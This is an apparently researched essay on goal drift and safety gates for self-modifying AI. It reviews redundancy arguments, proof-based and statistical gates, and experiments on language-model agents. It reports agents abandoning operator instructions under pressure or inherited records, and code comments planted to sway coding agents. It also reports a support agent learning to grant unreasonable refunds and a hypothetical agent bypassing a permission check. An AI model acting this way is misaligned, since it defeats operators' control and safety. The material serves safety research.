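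The other participant objected that it would be hard to say where one agent ended and another began in a large network of machines running connected code. Their failures might also be correlated, since one part of the network could hijack another. Suppose that each agent that drifts has a 1% chance of taking over all the rest before they can replace it. Five agents produce about one drift every 20 years, so the chance of a takeover is about one in 2,000 per year, 50 times the risk from independent failures. Adding agents increases the chance of a takeover, because any of them could start one. With a hundred agents, the yearly risk would be about 1%, the same as for a single agent.

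This reply doesn't defeat the proposal, because designers could limit the damage one agent can do to another, for example by using separate hardware and restricting communication. But such barriers would make it harder for the agents to monitor one another and to act together against one that had gone wrong.

The sceptical participant also held that an AGI cannot correct harmful effects on its environment that it fails to detect or predict. Adding copies does not help if they all overlook the same effect, because none of them will object to it. The proposer answered that one can reason about a system without simulating it in full, and asked how any theorem capped an AI's ability to make itself more reliable. The sceptic pointed to a mathematical model that others were still developing, and the exchange ended without agreement. The proposer's calculation is sound for independent failures,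 but the sceptic had described a plausible mechanism for shared failures, without an estimate of how common they would be.

### An argument that misleads every copy

In the discussion of Forethought's summary, Wei Dai described a shared cause of failure that would leave no sign of disloyalty. He imagined a civilisation that has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the most pleasure and the least suffering. It fills space with hedonium, a hypothetical material designed to produce as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs then discovers an argument for a new design that would supposedly produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument exploits a flaw in reasoning that most of the civilisation's AIs share, and the new design actually serves some other purpose.

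Every AI in this story still means to produce pleasure, so a test of their motives would reveal no problem. A perfect copy of the original goal would not help, because the AIs believe they are following it. If they voted, most would favour the new design.

Finnveden broadly agreed. He wrote that it is an open question whether a civilisation that wants to keep thinking about its values will arrive at the right answer. It could repeat the reasoning under many different conditions and have many people and AIs review it. His best guess was that a competent civilisation aiming for correct answers would probably succeed, at least where correctness is well defined. He thought it would be hard to stay wrong forever if many truly open-minded people were dedicated to getting things right and had unlimited time. He was more pessimistic about people strongly attached to their current views.

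This argument assumes that the mistake can be repaired. A civilisation that discovers its error after a thousand years can change the design, provided that it still has resources and its AIs have not adopted another belief that stops them from looking for errors. Open-mindedness also carries a risk, because the same willingness to follow new arguments allowed the flawed one to spread.

The alternative is to block dangerous reasoning before it spreads. Dai did not see how anyone could design a filter that reliably caught every argument that could exploit a flaw, since the designers might share the flaw. Finnveden suggested being "unreasonably conservative". Most AIs would do only their narrow jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything resembling ethics or philosophy. He added that this seemed like a bad idea. Dai doubted that technological work could be kept separate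 from philosophy, because deciding how to use a new technology safely often involves philosophical questions.

A civilisation could also lock in one design of hedonium, so that no argument about the nature of pleasure could change it. Dai pointed out that the chosen design might be flawed or far from the best. The AIs could also still fall for a faulty argument about strategy, such as one claiming that they could get more hedonium made elsewhere through acausal trade, in which parties that can't communicate cooperate by predicting each other's choices.

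Riedel replied that Forethought was arguing that lock-in is feasible, not that it is desirable or likely. Dai questioned whether feasibility means much without considering what must be sacrificed. If the only way to keep values stable sacrificed 99% of what the universe could be worth, he thought that loss would matter more than the feasibility. Lock-in already seemed feasible to him with extreme sacrifices, so his disagreement was about how large the sacrifice would have to be. A civilisation that stops asking difficult questions may keep its goals for millions of years, but if it keeps asking them, its AIs need to reason well enough that they don't all accept the same bad answer.

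An institution could measure part of this danger by giving its AIs persuasive arguments that it knows are false and counting how often every copy accepts the same one. The test would miss any false argument that had also persuaded the testers.

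## Proofs and error budgets for self-modification

Redundant copies can stop one faulty AI from deciding for a whole institution, but they don't identify which self-modifications are safe. A safety gate is meant to do that by accepting or rejecting each proposed modification. The gate could require a mathematical proof, run a statistical test, or check that the modified AI stays close to a version engineers have already found safe. In the calculations that follow, a step is one proposed modification.

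### Why an agent would check its successors

An AI may have its own reasons to use a gate. Omohundro's book-loving agent resists becoming a book burner because it judges the change by the goal it has now. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. It is part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and keeping their final goals intact.

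*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. Suppose the water system gives up the goal of safe water at noon. Until noon it does everything the goal requires, and after noon it no longer has the goal, so it never fails to pursue a goal it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes one common reading of the requirement that helps explain the argument, on which a person who has an end but doesn't intend the necessary means can become coherent either by intending the means or by dropping the end.

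A defender of the paper explained in an online discussion that keeping a goal usually does make an agent more likely to achieve it. The paper claims only that abandoning the goal isn't irrational. It doesn't predict what any agent will do, which is mostly what designers need to know. An AI that chooses actions by their expected effect on water quality will treat accepting retraining as one more action, and will reject it if it expects worse water. It makes this choice before the retraining, so it still judges by its current goal.

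In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to find that instrumental rationality biases agents with randomly chosen desires towards preserving those desires. A bias allows exceptions, such as an AI that cares only about the present moment, which has no such reason to protect its future goals. An AI will also be indifferent to a change of goal that would never alter what it does. Even an AI with a strong motive to keep its goals may mistakenly approve a modification that corrupts them.

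### Paying for the risk once

Yudkowsky's argument about a billion modifications led him to favor proof because a long series of proofs can share one source of error. Suppose an AI accepts a change only if it can prove from a fixed set of axioms that the change preserves its goals, and there is a 1% chance that the axioms are false. If the axioms are true, every change it accepts preserves its goals, so the goals have at least a 99% chance of surviving all the changes, even a billion of them.

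This method deliberately gives all the steps a shared cause of failure. It resembles the case of a design that either has a hidden flaw or doesn't, except that engineers know to look for the flaw in the axioms, which they can spend years examining before the first modification.

Some risk still recurs. A chip error might make the AI accept an invalid proof, although redundant computation can make such errors extremely rare. The axioms must also describe the AI's surroundings and define its goal. If the AI replaces its picture of the world, as de Blanc's agent did when it learned quantum physics, it needs new axioms, which might be false. A valid proof does not protect against axioms that define safe water incorrectly.

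Steinhardt, who proposed the martingale approach, doubted that an AI could prove its modifications safe or would need to. He pointed out that almost any kind of learning is self-modification, so AI systems modify themselves all the time. Yudkowsky accepted that the eventual solution might not use theorems, but he expected it to resemble logic in some respects.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

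An AI can't approve a successor by proving in advance that each of its actions will be safe, because a more capable successor will do things the AI can't foresee. The AI has to base its trust on general facts about how the successor makes decisions, a requirement that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean principle in 2013.

Suppose the AI reasons from a set of axioms, T, and designs a successor that will act only when it can prove from T that an action is safe. To approve this successor, the AI needs to prove the following for every action:

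if T proves that the action is safe, then the action is safe

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a sound set of axioms T can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The theorem states that if T can prove "if T proves P, then P", T can already prove P itself. So if T could prove "if T proves this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including poisoning the water.

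The AI could approve a successor that uses T if it reasoned from stronger axioms: T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. But the successor would face the same problem and could approve only a design with weaker axioms than its own. After enough generations, the axioms would be too weak to prove anything useful.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this obstacle in work on "tiling" agents. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them, so they repeat from one version of the agent to the next like tiles on a floor. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't prove that any such agent would tile. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch proofs of tiling for some agents that maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average value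 of the possible outcomes.

Agents of this kind can have reasons to rewrite themselves. For example, suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $10 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. After heads, an ordinary agent refuses, because paying brings it nothing. But before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average, so the ordinary agent would want to turn itself into one. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this motive, because an updateless agent already does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in.

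Demski and colleagues first consider an updateless agent that chooses its whole plan in a single calculation. If outcomes depend only on how the agent behaves, it never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, because some other plan produces the same behaviour without the modification. But this agent has already decided everything, so it never has to trust a later version of itself, and no powerful AI could realistically plan this way.

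The paper then considers an agent that makes each decision when the situation arises. It knows the rule it will use later, but not what it will decide. This agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself either, but the proof needs strong assumptions. Each modification may change only one response to one situation. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is, like a chess player who knows the value of the next move before finding it.

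Demski and colleagues call these results preliminary and far from practical advice. A realistic agent wouldn't have had time to work out all the consequences of its beliefs. Its earliest beliefs might be almost arbitrary, so it would be unwise to follow commitments based on them. Demski and colleagues conjecture some conditions that might lead to a more realistic theorem, but hadn't proved one by March 2025.

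For long-run drift, the most limiting assumption is that every self-modification works exactly as intended. The theorems show that an agent has no motive to change itself, but they don't bound the chance that a faulty modification changes its goals by accident, the risk that accumulates over a billion steps.

### A statistical test for each change

The Gödel machine, a design that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is more useful than continuing unchanged. Such proofs are hard to find for systems that learn from noisy data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test.

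The system proposes a change and may try it out informally. If the change looks promising, the system freezes the old and new versions and compares them on fresh data. It adopts the new version only if the test shows an improvement in a score that its designers chose in advance. The system can't alter the score, the test or the record of past attempts.

Every test has some chance of passing a change that brings no improvement. Wu and colleagues limit the total risk with an error budget, a fixed overall chance of error that they divide among all future tests. If the shares add up to 1%, the chance of ever accepting a non-improving change is at most 1%, because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. The tests don't have to be independent, but each test's chance of error must stay within its share given everything that has happened so far.

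For an unlimited number of changes, the allowances must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Suppose they shrink as 1/n^2. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on adds up to π^2/6, the allowance for change n under a 1% budget is

0.01 × 6/(π^2 × n^2) ≈ 0.0061/n^2

The first change uses 61% of the budget and the first ten use 94%. By the thousandth, the allowance is about 6 × 10^-9.

An engineer relying on testing alone would have to apply the 3/n rule to show that the risk of losing the system's goals at a given change was within that change's allowance. The table compares the number of failure-free trials this takes with the number of comparisons that is enough to test for average improvement. The last column uses a formula from Wu and colleagues and assumes that the change raises accuracy by ten percentage points and that the test detects such a change at least 90% of the time.

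| Change | Allowance | Failure-free trials to bound the risk | Comparisons to show improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 500 | 2,900 |
| 10 | 6 × 10^-5 | 50,000 | 4,300 |
| 1,000 | 6 × 10^-9 | 500 million | 6,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 × 10^-15 | 500 trillion | 10,500 |

The test of improvement needs far fewer observations because it measures an average, but this also means it can miss rare disasters. A change that raised accuracy by ten points but caused a catastrophe once in a million uses would probably pass at step 1,000, and the chance of seeing the catastrophe in the 6,900 comparisons would be less than 1%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method puts no limit on catastrophic losses.

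The bound also applies to the chosen score, which may not reflect the system's goals. If the water system were scored only on years when safety and cost did not conflict, its score could rise even as a change made cost the system's only goal. Every test has this weakness. If there is a 5% chance that the score leaves out something essential, cutting the error budget from 1% to 0.01% would reduce the total risk only from about 6% to about 5%.

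Wu and colleagues credit a related idea to Jean Feng and co-authors, who in 2021 studied rules for approving updates to programs that make medical predictions. If a regulator approves any update that is not much worse than the current version, each approval can make the product slightly worse, and the losses add up, which Feng and co-authors called bio-creep. Wu and colleagues prevent this decline, at least in whatever the score measures, by requiring each new version to beat the last on the same score.

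### What the budget costs in practice

Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program that chooses settings for a numerical calculation. They ran it 2,000 times, with 40 proposed changes in each run. When the program relied only on a quick trial of eight comparisons, it adopted at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of runs. With the error budget, it adopted none, and its final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate for each change and no overall budget also made no errors, performed slightly better than the budgeted method, and used fewer comparisons.

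In simulations with artificial improvements, the budget reduced the share of runs with any non-improving change from 3.4–4.0% to 0.15–0.20%. Nearly all the non-improving changes it prevented would have had no effect. The budget also blocked useful changes. When the largest possible improvements were small, the system accepted about 0.3 useful changes per run with the budget and 1.3 without it.

Another experiment used the method to train an image classifier. The system adopted the first proposed change, which raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points in a test on 25,000 randomly drawn images, and rejected the second, which showed no gain. This shows that the procedure works with real training, but one run with two proposals can't establish an error rate over thousands of steps. None of the experiments measured whether a system kept its goals.

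A gate with an ever-smaller allowance may eventually stop accepting changes. Wu and colleagues prove that this happens if each test uses at most a fixed number of fresh observations, each recorded only as favourable or unfavourable. The expected number of changes accepted over an unlimited series is then finite, though it may be so large that the limit has no practical effect. Making the tests progressively longer can avoid this limit. As the table shows, they need to grow only slowly if each useful change brings the same gain, but much faster if the gains shrink, because a gain one-tenth as large needs a hundred times as many comparisons.

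### A limit on gates that classify changes

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) claims there is a more general conflict between safety and continued improvement. It sets two conditions for a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed change. The probabilities of accepting an unsafe change at each step must have a finite sum, which gives the system some chance of never accepting one. The probabilities of accepting a safe change must have an infinite sum, so that improvement never stops.

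His theorem concerns gates that classify changes. Such a gate measures some features of a proposed change and accepts it if they look safe enough. The theorem assumes that every combination of features found in a safe change also occurs in some unsafe one. A stricter gate then lets through fewer unsafe changes but also fewer safe ones.

Suppose a gate gives each change a score. Scores for safe and unsafe changes both follow bell curves, and the average safe change scores one standard deviation higher than the average unsafe one. If the gate accepts 1% of unsafe changes, it can accept at most 9% of safe ones. If it accepts only one unsafe change in a million, it can accept at most about one safe change in 11,000. A standard inequality relates the two rates for every threshold:

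rate for safe changes ≤ 2.72 × (rate for unsafe changes)^(2/3)

Under the 1% budget, the acceptance rate for unsafe changes is 0.0061/n^2, so the acceptance rate for safe changes is at most about 0.09/n^(4/3). This bound sums to about 0.33 over all n, so the gate will on average accept fewer than one safe change, however many the system proposes.

The theorem extends this reasoning to any budget whose allowances shrink at least as fast as 1/n^p, for some p greater than 1, provided safe and unsafe changes overlap enough. It doesn't cover every budget with a finite sum. If the allowances shrink as 1/(n × (log n)^2), for example, a classifier can in principle meet both conditions. Scrivens acknowledges this exception but thinks the faster-shrinking budgets are the ones that matter in practice.

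He also calculates a ceiling that applies to any budget over a fixed number of changes. If the allowances for a million changes add up to 1, which is a generous budget, a gate whose scores differ by one standard deviation can accept at most 87 safe changes. But the ceiling rises steeply as the scores become more informative. The same formula gives these results for a million changes:

| Gap between average scores | Most safe changes the gate can accept |
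|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 87 |
| 2 standard deviations | about 3,000 |
| 3 standard deviations | about 40,000 |
| 5 standard deviations | about 600,000 |

Combining 25 independent tests, each with a gap of one standard deviation, produces a gap of five standard deviations. A gate that tests later changes more thoroughly can therefore keep accepting improvements. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that information about each change stays limited. But if all 25 tests miss the same unsafe changes, running more tests like them won't expose those changes.

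### The proposed escape

Scrivens argues that verification avoids the conflict. His example is a small neural network that steers a robot past obstacles. Engineers test a starting version on a fixed list of journeys and record *m*, the closest the robot comes to any obstacle. They also find a number *L* such that changing the network's settings by a distance *d* moves the robot's path by at most *L* × *d*. The gate accepts any change that keeps the settings within *m*/*L* of the starting version. The robot's path then moves by less than *m*, so it can't hit an obstacle on any of the listed journeys.

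This gate accepts some safe changes and never accepts an unsafe one. It succeeds because no unsafe changes lie within the distance it allows from the starting version, so the overlap that the theorem assumes doesn't exist there. Scrivens treats this result as a basic difference between verification and classification, but checking the distance is also a way of classifying changes, and a classifier that measured the same distance could do equally well. A gate needs information that separates at least some safe changes from all unsafe ones, and mathematical proof is one way to get it.

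The guarantee holds only near the starting version. The gate could accept an unlimited number of changes, but the controller would never move far from that version. To go further, engineers have to check a new version and define a new safe region around it. If they estimate *L* instead of proving it, each new region adds another chance of error, and the risk accumulates again.

### Scrivens's experiments

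In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested 18 classifier gates on a robot controller with 240 settings, and all 18 failed his two conditions. About 19% of the proposed changes, which altered the settings at random, were safe. A simple neural network accepted 42% of the safe changes and 37% of the unsafe ones. A version that he retrained as new data came in accepted only 2% of unsafe changes, but it also accepted just 1% of safe ones and rejected everything after the 42nd step. A deeper network that classified all its training examples correctly still accepted many unsafe changes.

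Most of these failures reveal little about the theorem. Scrivens generally ran the classifiers at fixed thresholds, and a gate that accepts unsafe changes at any constant rate, however small, will fail the finite-sum condition. In a test on artificial data with a gap of two standard deviations, the best classifier accepted 86% of safe changes and 18.5% of unsafe ones, and he counted it as a failure because it did not meet this condition. A better experiment would make the thresholds stricter over time and measure how many safe changes still got through.

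The distance gate accepted all 500 changes in its own trial on the same controller, and all of them were safe. A gate that accepted everything would have scored just as well. The changes were also about 30 times smaller than those in the classifier tests. On changes that large, the distance gate would accept fewer than one in a million.

Scrivens then let the controller move through a series of safe regions. In a simulation of a robot arm, moving through ten regions in a row improved performance with no unsafe changes accepted. When he added obstacles, four of five runs had no errors, but the fifth accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks. A correct value of *L* would have ruled these out on the journeys he checked, so his estimate of *L* was probably too low.

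His largest test used Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, during 200 steps of further training. The distance gate accepted 158 steps without any safety test. The other 42 went to a test with ten adversarial prompts, and all passed. When Scrivens used 50 prompts instead, the gate accepted 151 steps, and 20 of the remaining 49 failed the test. Scrivens regards the gate as validated because it accepted a similar share of steps in both runs, but it did not keep the model safe in the second run, where the final model also failed the test.

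Scrivens used proven values of *L* for small controllers, with up to 17,408 settings, but had to estimate it for language models. He also derived a provable formula for language models, but in a model the size of Qwen-7B it gives a safe region large enough for only about two training steps. Checking a new region after every two steps would save little work over checking every step.

Scrivens is the sole author of both papers, so the experiments aren't an independent check of the theory. The theorem's central inequality is well established, as he points out, and the rest of the proof takes only a few lines. In the September 2026 revision of their paper, Wu and colleagues separately prove that tests with limited evidence eventually stop accepting changes. That supports the general idea that a finite error budget conflicts with endless improvement, but it doesn't test Scrivens's claim that verification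 is the only practical way to resolve the conflict. Their own method offers another way, collecting more evidence before each later change.

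## Experiments on goal drift in language-model agents

A safety gate inspects proposed changes to a system's code or weights. But a language-model agent can abandon its goal without any such change, because its next action depends on its context, which is the running text of instructions, messages and its own earlier actions. Researchers have begun to measure how often this happens. Their experiments cover dozens or hundreds of steps, not billions, but they can test how a failure at one step affects the chance of failure at the next, which the calculations had to assume.

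### A fund manager under pressure

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* is the published version of Arike, Donoway and colleagues' technical report on the simulated investment fund. It tested two models from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku) and two from OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini). A step is one trading quarter, in which the agent receives new prices and messages and buys or sells shares. In the simplest test, the agent faced pressure from emails and news for 30 quarters. When the goal was profit and the messages favoured low emissions, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the goals reversed, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. In the profit version, the more capable models drifted more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, and the two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

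In those runs, the instructions only stated the goal. When the researchers added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other completely, drift nearly disappeared. Some of the apparent drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a manager told to maximise profits could assume that the investors' complaints about pollution still mattered.

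In a harder test, the agent's final goal was low emissions, but its instructions told it to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to low emissions and sell its high-emission shares. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters. The longest filled about 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and a full run could exceed 100,000. The researchers scored the ten quarters after the profit phase in two ways. The action score measured new investments, as before. The inaction score measured how much more of the final portfolio was in high-emission shares than in an undisturbed run.

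Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, and longer profit phases made the drift worse. GPT-4o mini drifted after only 16 quarters, even without messages pressuring it. The agents failed more by inaction than by action. For example, an agent might buy the right shares but not sell the old ones.

Arike and colleagues describe Claude 3.5 Sonnet's adherence as nearly perfect beyond 100,000 tokens, which seems too generous. The model had an action score of zero in all 240 runs, but its inaction score was 0.72 when they combined the longest profit phase with pressure. On average, its fund finished those runs with 72 percentage points more of its portfolio in high-emission shares than it should have, although the instructions had told it to sell them.

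The researchers also asked each agent at the end which goal it was following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always named the original goal. GPT-4o mini usually named a different one, or a mixture, in the runs that combined the change of course with pressure. GPT-4o mini's answers suggest that it had not simply traded carelessly, but they are weak evidence of a lasting change because it produced them from the same context that had shaped its trades.

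### The influence of the agent's own record

Arike and colleagues tested why longer profit phases caused more drift. They replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token. Drift fell well below its original level on almost every measure, so the distance between the instructions and the later decisions was not the main cause. They also erased the context at the end of the profit phase but kept the instructions and the fund's holdings. Drift then no longer rose with the length of the phase, which ruled out the portfolio's growing complexity as the cause.

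The remaining explanation is the agent's record of its own actions. After 32 quarters of pursuing profit, the agent has 32 examples of doing so in its context, and language models tend to continue patterns. In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the agent's past replies with meaningless text. Agents did worse the more meaningless text there was, and the models most affected tended to be those that had drifted most before. But most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the result only suggestive. The erased-context test is stronger evidence, because the trend disappeared when the record was removed.

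Copying past behaviour can also protect a goal. An agent that resists pressure in its first few quarters has examples of resistance to copy, which may be why models kept to their goals under pressure alone but struggled when they had to change what they were doing. Each step without drift may therefore lower the risk at later steps, while a failure raises it.

*Inherited Goal Drift* tested whether newer models drift, both on their own and when they continue another agent's record. With a strongly worded profit goal, GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B all had drift scores of about zero through 30 quarters of pressure. Only the older GPT-4o mini drifted. The researchers then took one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each of the other models continue it for ten more quarters.

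Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The "thinking" versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which write out their reasoning before they answer, usually identified the correct goal but struggled to bring the fund back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently brought the fund back. When the inherited record also included a change of course after 32 quarters, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently recovered within ten quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly but didn't sell the shares they had inherited.

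Some models also continued their past behavior after their instructions changed. In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and the researchers then rewrote its original instructions to require low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the thinking version of Claude usually switched too. Operators who find that an agent has drifted may therefore need to clear the record of its past actions as well as restate its goal.

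The size of the effect depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most models that took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure returned to the insurance rule, and only Qwen3-235B drifted notably. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than rebalancing a portfolio. Because an agent that followed the insurance rule perfectly would make sicker patients wait, these scores measure how closely an agent follows an instruction, not how good its conduct is.

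These experiments used only five or ten runs per model, and results often varied widely between runs. A quick test of obedience also did not predict the outcome. When a user's message contradicted the original instructions, Qwen3-235B followed those instructions more often than any model outside the GPT family, but it was among the most vulnerable to an inherited record.

### Errors that breed errors

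When an agent reads its own record, each failure becomes part of the input for later steps. Suppose an agent defects at 0.2% of steps if its last step was sound, but at 80% of steps if it has just defected. Over a long run, it defects at about 1% of steps, in bursts that last five steps on average. Starting from a sound step, it has an 82% chance of completing 100 steps without defecting, compared with 37% for an agent that defects at the same average rate but independently at each step.

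Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of dependence in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task simple enough to control completely. A model received a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn it had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. Almost all the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors by the 15th turn.

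If accuracy p were the same at every turn, the chance of a flawless record would fall to a half after

ln(0.5) / ln(p)

turns, or 69 turns at 99% accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell as the task went on. This was not because early mistakes spoiled later totals, since Sinha and colleagues judged each turn by whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, right or wrong.

To find the cause, the researchers rewrote the models' past answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The smaller models did somewhat worse than at the start even when all their past answers were correct, so length alone had some effect. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their past answers were correct, but made more mistakes when some were wrong. In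 ordinary runs, a difficult task might cause both the earlier and the later errors, but because the researchers set the error rate themselves, they could conclude that past errors caused new ones.

With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy stayed stable even when every past answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that training for success makes these models less likely to continue a pattern, or that the models start fresh on each turn because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the context. Removing past answers also helped models that did not use thinking, but asking them to check their work did not fully solve the problem.

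Thinking was less reliable in the trading simulation, where some models worked out the correct goal but still failed to restore the fund. One possible reason is that an agent that inherits a portfolio has to reverse many earlier decisions, while the addition task never requires a model to undo anything.

### Coding agents and the pull of trained values

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested agents on more realistic work in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 a series of 12 programming requests, with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. In a payment service, for example, they instructed the agent to save time by relying on an earlier login check instead of verifying the user again before each sensitive operation. The code also contained comments in favour of the opposite,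 ranging from tips by colleagues to official-looking notices.

GPT-5 mini followed this instruction at first but violated it in every run by the ninth request. It drifted little when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed. In a separate project, the instruction told agents to send user records without removing personal details. GPT-5 mini always complied without hostile comments and almost never complied with them present. The researchers shuffled the 12 requests in each run, so the rise in violations cannot have come from harder requests arriving later. It could have come from the growing number of hostile comments or from the agent's own earlier violations, but the experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

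Two of the models mostly drifted towards security and privacy, values that developers probably reinforce during training. Arike and colleagues had similarly noticed that pressure worked best when messages appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm. In the terms used here, GPT-5 mini defected from its instruction, but the values it learned in training may not have changed. The company that wrote the instruction would call this a failure, but the model's developer might endorse it.

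A goal that exists only in the instructions may therefore be less stable than one trained into the network. But trained values are not completely stable. Grok Code Fast 1 exported personal data against its instructions when comments said the data would be useful. An attacker could also exploit a model's good values, for instance by inventing a security concern to stop it from following a legitimate order.

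These runs also suggest that agents running the same model may not drift independently. The ten runs of GPT-5 mini in the payment service kept separate records, yet all ten were violating the instruction by the ninth request, so a majority vote among them would have endorsed the violation. The agents shared a network and faced similar pressures, which outweighed any differences in what they had read.

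Grok Code Fast 1's violations at different steps were correlated. In the payment service, one of its ten runs violated the instruction at all 12 steps and the other nine never did, for an average rate of 10%. If each step had carried an independent 10% risk, a given run would have had a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing at all 12. Something must have linked the steps in that run, perhaps a comment the agent read early on or a first choice that it then repeated.

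Saebo and colleagues used small codebases and somewhat contrived instructions that forced a choice between two values. Some violations in runs without hostile comments were probably accidental, because a second model checking for deliberate violations found none in those runs.

### Agents that update their own memory or weights

In all these experiments, the operators could have restored the agent by restarting it with an empty context. That may not work if the agent has saved lessons to a permanent memory or retrained its own network. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied how these kinds of self-improvement affect safety.

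A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems and summarising the strategies that had worked. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before these rounds and 54.4% with the summaries in its context, although the network itself had not changed. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

A simulated customer-service agent failed more suddenly. It stored its experiences through 100 rounds of customer conversations, and the researchers tested it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The logs showed that in the previous ten rounds it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It had learned to connect refunds with good ratings and applied this lesson to later customers.

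Retraining produced a slower decline in safety. Shao and colleagues trained a model for 200 steps using Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. They tested safety every ten steps and found that it declined gradually. They note that self-training can damage safety even if the training data contains nothing explicitly harmful. The steady decline looks more like a persistent bias than like random changes that partly cancel out.

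Self-improvement can also undermine redundancy. Independent attempts reduce risk only if the process that combines them favours the safe ones. Another system searched for the best way to organise its coding work and arrived at a design that made three attempts and had a model choose between them. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The choosing model tended to choose more detailed answers, which were sometimes more harmful. If each of three independent attempts were harmful 54.4% of the time and the model always chose a harmful one when there was at least one, the rate would be 91%.

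Shao and colleagues tried to repair the damage. When they told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training for one self-trained model raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%. Neither repair restored the original level of safety, but both were simple, so the results do not show that the damage was permanent. In a separate set of 40 cases, the models behaved unsafely only when they had memories to draw on, which suggests that deleting memories can restore safe behavior when the network itself is unchanged. But the agent would also lose whatever useful lessons it had stored.

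These results are closer to drift than the trading results are, because the changes can last into future tasks. But an agent may stop refusing harmful requests because it has become so focused on completing tasks that it no longer recognises the danger, rather than because it has acquired a harmful goal.

Repeated failures also do not show how a fault spreads. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of later work, gives the example of a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check, saves the trick as a reusable skill and scores well with it. A model trained on the agent's work might learn the same trick. But several descendants of an AI could also misbehave in the same way because of a shared cause, such as a flaw in the model they all started from. Gong and colleagues propose tracing where each saved lesson came from and testing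 the descendants separately. This matters for repair because deleting the original skill stops the fault only if the descendants have not already learned it.

### Do agents have a half-life?

Measurements of task success provide more data than the goal-drift experiments, though about a different kind of failure. In Ord's constant-risk model, which counts each minute of human working time as a step, an agent with half-life H completes a task of length t with probability

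(1/2)^(t/H)

The half-life is the agent's 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Its 80% horizon is the value of t that makes this probability 0.8, which is

H × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 × H

The model therefore predicts that any agent's 80% horizon is 32% of its 50% horizon, and that its 99% horizon is about a seventieth of its 50% horizon.

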